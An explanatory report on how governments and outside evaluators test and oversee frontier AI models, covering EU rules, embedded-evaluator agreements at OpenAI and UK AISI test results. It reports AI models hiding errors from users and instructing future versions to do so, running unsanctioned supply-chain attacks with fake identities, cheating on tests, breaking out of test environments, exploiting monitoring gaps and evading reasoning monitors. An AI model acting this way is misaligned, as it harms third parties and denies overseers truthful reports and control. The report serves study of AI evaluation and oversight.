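Europe has gone furthest in regulating AI. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

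The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, 3 per cent would be $1.2 billion. In September a spokesman said that the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

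So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers its first formal letters, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but the Commission still had no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

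Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that the rules do not require third-party testing. The disagreement may be partly due to the code of practice that accompanies the Act, which is more detailed but binds only the companies that sign it.

An open letter from civil society groups, politicians and researchers argues that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. It urges the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims and to move on from information requests to evaluations, removal from the market and fines (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has committed to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. For now, it has ample authority but less ability to check for itself whether a developer is telling the truth, which is roughly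 the reverse of Britain's position.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues covers twenty "AI middle-powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. They include the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers read primary texts, including statutes, draft bills and national strategies, but excluded anything on defence. They found 101 relevant instruments and recorded each provision separately, noting who had to do what and with what legal force. If a complete search found nothing in one of the study's four areas of governance, they counted it as a finding. Experts on each jurisdiction then checked the findings.

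Of the 382 provisions counted in the study, only 85, or 22 per cent, are binding. The proportion is far lower for provisions on testing or checking AI. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 such provisions, but only six of those provisions are in binding law. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (According to the study's abstract, only the EU has such a duty, so South Korea's place is uncertain.) Ninety provisions involve self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice.

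Most of the provisions also name a kind of test, such as safety testing or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), without setting a threshold, a benchmark or a condition for failure. An official could order a test under such a rule and have no basis in the text for calling the results bad. Only four provisions, in New South Wales and India, concern whether people can stop or override a system, the ability they would most need if a model began acting on its own.

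The study describes what the texts require, not what companies do, and a text's legal status can be a poor guide to whether companies follow it. Japan has no binding law in the sample, yet an expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers built their framework partly from the EU AI Act, which explains some of the EU's high coverage. Counting provisions measures how much governments have written, which may have little to do with how strict they are. Even allowing for these limits, the pass marks are still missing, and a company that is eager to obey needs to know what result is good enough.

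Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have some kind of evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues think the bodies outside the EU lack authority rather than capability.

### International bodies

National institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It can help them compare methods, but it can't give them powers that most of them lack in their own countries.

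The UN General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states discuss it. Neither inspects developers. The panel called the Hugging Face break-in "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control over AI, according to Biometric Update. The Dialogue meets next in May 2027.

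In September, 21 countries and the EU called for oversight that would go further. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, by qualified evaluators with sufficient access, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign the call.

### Would a new body be redundant?

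The table sorts these arrangements by function.

| Function | Who does it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing before release** | UK AISI, CAISSI and the NSA's process, all by consent | A duty on developers to take part |
| **Compelling access** | The EU AI Office | An equivalent in the US or the UK |
| **Examining models used only in-house** | Developers themselves, with summaries to California | An outsider with a right to look |
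| **Restricting a model** | The EU in its own market; the US government ad hoc | A settled American procedure |
| **Collecting incident reports** | The EU and California, with New York from 2027 | Anyone who combines reports across developers and countries |
| **Recognising foreign results** | Nobody | Shared thresholds and methods |

The argument that a new body would be redundant is strongest for the first row. Another organisation that tested models with developers' agreement would compete with UK AISI and CAISI for the same scarce specialists and the limited time developers allow for testing. Congress could fund more tests through CAISI without creating a new body, but more funding wouldn't give CAISI a right to access models.

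**Compulsory access outside the EU.** European law might make compulsory access unnecessary elsewhere if developers applied its standards worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe two views on whether they would. On one, a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving full documentation to Europeans and the legal minimum to everyone else. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and changing them for each market would cost too much, so signatories will keep them everywhere. Both views could be right. A safeguard built to satisfy EU regulators would probably protect Americans too, but the US government wouldn't learn from a confidential report filed in the EU that a model was dangerous, or gain any power to delay its release.

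**Models used only inside companies.** Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The summer's break-ins happened during testing of unreleased models, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt whether the Act applies to them. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market, but even then the Commission could act only after the accident.

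American arrangements have a similar gap. The executive order lets a developer ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, but the 30-day window is tied to a planned release, and a company may use a model internally for months without planning to release it. The White House Accord extends to training, so on paper it covers these models better than most of the laws do, but it is voluntary. A new body with a legal right of entry would do something here that no existing body clearly can.

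**Combining incident reports.** Virkkunen's complaint about the missing overall picture applies outside the EU too. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires one company or agency to report on what it controls, and that no body is responsible for combining the reports. If agents from three developers escaped through the same kind of flaw, each regulator might see an isolated mishap. A central office could fill this gap with fairly modest powers, provided governments passed on their reports.

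**Recognition of another country's results.** The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations carried systemic risk, although the developer could try to rebut that. California's definition of a frontier model begins at 10²⁶, so it would exclude the same model. South Korea sets the same threshold as California and adds two further conditions, so its rules wouldn't cover the model either. The model's status under the American executive order would depend on a classified score. The EU might therefore have a test result to share, but California and South Korea would have no category for it.

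A bigger model would reach all the computing thresholds, but one government could accept another's "pass" only if both knew what passing meant. Few of the texts in the twenty-jurisdiction study define a pass, and a foreign regulator can't check a benchmark that the NSA keeps secret. Governments could still agree on the required level of safety and share the confidential test questions only with approved testers.

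Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards that would begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports. Biometric Update notes that such a convention would still have to settle whether jurisdictions would recognise each other's evaluations, and whether an international body would enforce anything itself. An industry authority could draft common tests sooner, but its certificate would have legal effect abroad only if governments there accepted it. Those governments would have to trust both the test and the access the foreign tester had been given.

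## What evaluators are allowed to see

An evaluator's access can range from an ordinary chatbot account to a desk in the developer's office. Deeper access lets evaluators answer questions they otherwise couldn't, but it also shows them more of what the company would rather keep private.

### From queries to training records

While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI published this finding itself. Whether an outsider could have found this depends on the level of access.

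An evaluator with query access to the finished model types requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. This is enough to learn whether the model will help with a dangerous task and whether someone can talk it out of refusing. The evaluator might also catch it hiding an error. But a refusal doesn't show what the model could do without its safeguards, and the answers don't show what happened during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at the end of training, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs.

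An evaluator who gets an early checkpoint of a model has more time to report a problem, but still sees only the model's answers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveyed developers about their safety practices, that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was about to launch.

Evaluators can learn more about a model's underlying ability if they can query it with safeguards removed. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer. An evaluator can use a railfree version to estimate what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards. The raw chain of thought may also show that the model noticed an error but didn't mention it in its reply. But all this evidence comes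 from the evaluator's own tests, so it reveals little about how the model behaves when OpenAI's staff use it. METR also got written answers to a questionnaire about the company's key claims, which an evaluator could hardly check with queries alone.

The two kinds of query need separate reports. OpenAI (2026) points out that tests with lowered safeguards don't show how its public products ordinarily behave. A model might be very good at hacking in these tests but refuse nearly every hacking request from customers.

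With the weights, an evaluator can study the model's internal activity, or train a copy to see whether a little extra training brings out an ability that ordinary tests missed. Internal activity might reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. But researchers can't yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights, and the weights don't show what the company does with the model. Someone who had only the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol might find that it tends to conceal errors without being able to tell how that tendency began.

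For that, the evaluator needs training data, logs, code and staff. Training records show which behaviour earned a reward, and logs show what the model did when nobody was testing it. An evaluator can read the code to check whether a monitor works as the company describes. Staff know where to look, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that they "help you find your blind spots". Even with this access, an evaluator may find nothing because the records it received were incomplete.

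A short review at OpenAI suggests that the deepest access is worth having. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its own AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This flaw was in the company's systems, so querying a finished model would have been a poor way to find it. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

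### What an auditor could conclude

An auditor who had to take the company's word that its documents were complete may deserve less trust than one who saw the same documents and could check. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can support in a claim, such as a developer's claim that its monitors watch every internal use of a model.

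At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and draws conclusions mainly about one system. For example, the auditor could conclude that a monitor caught most of the misbehaviour in a test, assuming that the company provided the monitor it actually uses. The paper treats AAL-1 as the highest level that audits had reached in January 2026 and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

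At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risk across the whole organisation. An auditor could compare the claim with logs and interviews, and conclude that monitoring was adequate across the company unless someone had deliberately concealed a gap. AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.

At AAL-3, the auditor would make even fewer assumptions and might search for uses of the model that the company had not mentioned. Only AAL-4 would rule out deception serious enough to matter, so the auditor could say that the company was not hiding any important unmonitored use. A government that suspected a foreign developer of lying would want AAL-4, but Brundage and colleagues consider both AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

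Any of these conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks, so the paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds. METR and Redwood similarly specified that they had assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators who have the same access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that organisation's part, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of all four in his newsletter, thezvi.

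| Evaluator | What it assesses | Extent | What it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Checkpoints from the run, records of the model's work on tasks, monitoring records |
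| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers |
| **Goodfire** | Training runs, through the models' internal activity | An embedded team of researchers | Internal models and systems, in the vaguest terms of the four |

(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for success at tasks.)

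Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged subversion, whether strong tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News reports that the team can query intermediate checkpoints and see training records that include the model's reasoning and its rewards. Such evidence could explain how a model learned to hide its errors.

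The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold material merely for being unfavourable, but an outsider can't easily check that promise, since an unfavourable document may also contain a trade secret.

OpenAI controls Apollo's conversations with employees more tightly. It selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

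Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs for that week fall within the agreed scope, Apollo can confirm the gap and report it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the monitor. An engineer outside the approved group might never mention the gap, knowing that OpenAI would hear about the conversation. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration, and Mowshowitz expects this to discourage others.

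Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. This improves on the summer review, for which METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

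Transluce can't tell the public about its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It could well make the models safer, but it would give the public little independent evidence.

### How far the terms fall short

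"Employee-level access" is a vague standard, because companies restrict what their own employees can see. A salesperson at OpenAI presumably can't open the training code. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers published six days after Altman's pledge, is more exact. It would give evaluators access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. Its terms also include candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but would exclude sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

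Access is one of five minimum conditions in the letter. Companies should also:

- rely on independent evaluators who keep full editorial control;
- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree;
- allow evaluators to publish findings and evidence after a limited redaction process, and to speak directly to the board;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, for unflattering conclusions.

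OpenAI has gone some way towards the second of these by choosing four organisations with different specialities, but it has made much less progress on access. According to Von Arx, none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI's descriptions of the Apollo and Transluce projects both mention contact with researchers. A senior risk assessor who could speak only to colleagues on a list, and couldn't read what they wrote to each other, would have trouble doing the job.

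In October, METR had proposed much broader alignment assessments, which would try to establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones reports that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as its example. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the November scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

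The narrower assessment is still useful, because METR sets its own priorities within the run, and the largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible place to look for bad behaviour that existing tests have missed. But it won't be the broad survey that METR proposed, and it could miss problems that arise in other runs. None of the four agreements covers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

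OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired researchers, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He calls Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company is quietly abandoning. The written terms are closer to his account than to the pledge, though this is a first phase and later agreements could allow more access.

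OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That seems fair, but the accord is much easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge. Evaluators have also lowered their demands. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the forum's letter in a personal capacity, and two months later his organisation accepted terms below the letter's minimum. An evaluator that refused would have learned nothing about OpenAI's tests and might have hurt its chances of future access.

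### What other developers have agreed to

Anthropic promised employee-level access before OpenAI did. The forum's letter also cites public calls for embedded evaluators by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. OpenAI's experience is a reason to wait for the contracts before giving much credit for any of these statements.

For an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four rival companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one once the companies had approved which non-public details it could disclose.

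METR assessed the companies instead of waiting for individual releases, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. This partly addresses the problem of models that never reach the public. But much of the evidence about internal practice came from the companies' own accounts, and the companies controlled what the public learned of it.

An evaluator with access to a model may still not reach a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo examined a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February and declined to give any formal assessment. Evaluators need to be free to decline, because a company could otherwise present a brief, inconclusive test as approval.

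### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had too little time and too much material. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, worked on site. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

There was far more material than three people could read, so they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers and are much less reliable. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output often lacked key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. He also admitted that the field lacks good ways to work out what a group of AI agents is doing and why.

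The investigators could still check the agents' summaries against individual messages and logs, so positive findings may be fairly solid. Claims that something was absent are harder to trust, because nobody read all the records. More investigators and more days on site would have helped, but even with employee-level access, the investigators would have relied on AI tools for much of the reading.

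Apollo's six people and four months therefore give it far more staff and time. At about 20 working days a month, its team would have 480 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face team's three investigators over six days. These figures compare only the time each team gets to look around inside, because the two projects ask different questions and the Hugging Face team also worked outside OpenAI's offices.

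### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. According to the Reuters article carried by CNA, they worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. METR has tested internal models from four competitors, and someone who learned a valuable training method at one might find it hard to disregard while working with another. Weights are even more sensitive. A thief who copied them could remove the safeguards, and every extra person or machine with access gives thieves another way to reach them.

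Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers, and the tests are also risky. In August, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. A company that gives an evaluator a model with lowered safeguards has to trust the evaluator's security as well as its discretion.

OpenAI may also have legal reasons for caution. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's lawyers presumably don't want employees to discuss such incidents freely with people who publish reports, although keeping quiet protects the company more than the public.

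Practical arrangements can address many of these worries. METR's and Redwood's researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Evaluators could study weights in the same way, without holding a copy. For trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry, to protect auditors' independence. The wait would also make secrets less valuable by the time an auditor could take them to a rival.

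A report that contains dangerous details may need two versions, a full one for the company's board and sometimes a regulator, and a redacted one for the public. The AI Evaluator Forum would limit the time allowed for redaction so that a company couldn't delay publication indefinitely. Legal "safe harbours" could protect auditors from lawsuits over good-faith work, though Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practices.

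They also suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. This might let an evaluator search Slack, for example, without reading private messages. But the Hugging Face investigators found AI analysis unreliable even when they could look at the underlying records. An evaluator who couldn't see the records would have to trust the summary, and probably also the company that ran the system.

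Secrecy is a weaker justification for letting OpenAI choose whom assessors interview, because a non-disclosure agreement can cover conversations as well as documents. The company could reasonably object that an employee may be mistaken, and that a stray remark shouldn't become a published finding. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors before publication, which would address this objection without letting the company decide who may speak.

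## What the tests can and cannot show

Government testers have found dangers that ordinary users could hardly have found. In July 2025 specialists from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They discovered two security flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent had access to and impersonated the user on other websites. Finding the attack took expertise in both conventional hacking and AI agents.

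### Attacks that nobody requested

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These filters should detect and block hacking, so customers may never see the danger UK AISI looked for.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises that tested whether Astra would attack outsiders to finish a difficult task. An AI model wrote the exercises to the researchers' specifications. Each exercise's instructions named the networks Astra was allowed to attack. Astra usually started with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and with what looked like a working internet connection. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every command, so nothing reached a real computer. UK AISI ran each exercise five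 times, for up to 200 turns.

In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Some runs ended only because the model ran out of turns before it could open an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

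This is good evidence that Astra, without its filters, will sometimes attack third parties when a hard task isn't going well. It doesn't mean that 29 per cent of customers' hacking tasks would end this way. UK AISI modelled the exercises on recent incidents and designed them to bring out this behaviour, and it thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of it.

The result also doesn't show that Astra behaves worse than Sol in general. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in an OpenAI simulation covering 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. The two tests counted different things in different settings, so both rankings may be right. A company that wants an office assistant should probably care more about OpenAI's figure, and one that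 plans to leave an agent unsupervised on a difficult hacking task should care more about UK AISI's.

### Stopping too soon

Weak elicitation, such as stopping a test too early, makes a model look less capable than it is. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. Tokens cost money, so evaluators limit how many a model can use. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model was still making progress as it approached a limit of 100 million tokens.

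UK AISI has also used a much lower limit, 2.5 million tokens, to estimate how quickly hacking ability is growing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the estimated time for the length of task models could complete reliably to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models then did better than the faster trend predicted. The institute has since found that raising the token limit changes the apparent speed of progress as well as the scores.

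On 1 December 2026 UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The median run by the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is 29 times the lower limit of 2.5 million tokens, and an evaluator who had stopped there would almost certainly have reported that the model couldn't break in.

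The meaning of a failed test also depends on why the model failed. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems along the way. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

Tests can overstate the danger too. Zero Energy had no security staff to notice an intruder, and UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The researchers had also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more access at the start than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of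 Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Estimating the risk to a particular bank would require allowing for errors in both directions, and nobody has a reliable way to combine them.

A test can also become too easy. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Evaluators can no longer distinguish the two models by success rate, although they still can by speed and cost. A permanent evaluation body would have to keep paying for new tests just to keep measuring the newest models.

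### How to count a cheat

Evaluators also have to decide how to score models that cheat. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that all five models in one set of hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by doing things the instructions prohibited. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. If evaluators check only for the right answer, they will mistake successful cheating for the skill they meant to test. But if they fail every run that involves cheating, they may overlook an ability that a criminal could use.

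METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June varied widely with how it counted cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's estimates for Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Counting a cheat as a success rather than a failure raises the estimate. Forkast reports that METR concluded none of the figures was a robust measurement. A law that applied to models with a time horizon above 24 hours would cover Sol under two of the counts but not the third.

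Small differences in the instructions can have a similar effect. Astra attempted a full attack in 26 of 50 runs of the ten exercises that had most often led it to misbehave. After UK AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs (8 per cent). A developer could fairly object that the original instructions were vague, but customers write vague instructions too, and the clearer ones did not prevent every attempt.

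Astra also had no human to answer its questions. In the same ten exercises, it asked permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, and each time received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this message as approval in 44 per cent of runs. A human supervisor might have refused, so these figures apply better to agents that work alone than to closely supervised ones.

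The set-up also explains part, but not all, of a more serious episode. In July UK AISI gave agents access to the real internet during a hacking test, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project. The agents had no explicit instructions about using the internet, and OpenAI reports that UK AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that UK AISI agreed that nearly impossible tasks probably encourage such behaviour, but that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

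### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that concludes its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no real victim.

After the July episode, UK AISI ran its supply-chain test on eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also examines the models' chains of thought to see whether they treated the simulation as fake and, in cases where they held back, why. Astra's figure was slightly higher than in September.

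| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were fake | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 60% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 4.8** | 8% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5** | 1% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
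| **Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5.5** | 0% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |

Astra's figure is the hardest to interpret because the model usually stated that its surroundings were fabricated, and it might behave better if real people could be harmed. UK AISI still finds the behaviour concerning, partly because the attacks broke Astra's instructions whether or not the victims were real. Another reason not to dismiss such results is that in July Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as simulated.

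The low scores of the newer Anthropic models have the opposite problem. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, but the later models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60 per cent to almost zero reflects better conduct and how much better recognition of the test.

GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because its stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

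Asking a model what it would do does not reliably avoid these problems. In a reconstruction of the July episode, six of the seven models that UK AISI compared often continued the attack even though, when asked directly about the same circumstances, they said it would harm real people. An evaluator who relied on questions would have credited these models with judgement they did not apply while working.

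All these measurements of awareness rely on what a model writes in its chain of thought, but a model might recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers had instructed them to.

### Dangers that come before the test

A test shortly before release also comes too late for some risks, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI now accepts that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment, against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model.

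The obvious response is to test earlier and more often. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic, thorough assessments with reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and with continuous automated checks on whatever changes fastest. A finding would lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer held. This would suit internal deployment much better than a single review before launch, but an evaluator would need access for most of the year. More testing of unfinished models also creates more chances for accidents like those in July, so the evaluator's computers would have to be secure.

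### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose that a model gets through every run of a test without a failure. If each run has the same chance *p* of failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so

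*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 300 test runs without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 300. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 1 per cent. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks, that rate would produce about 10,000 failures.

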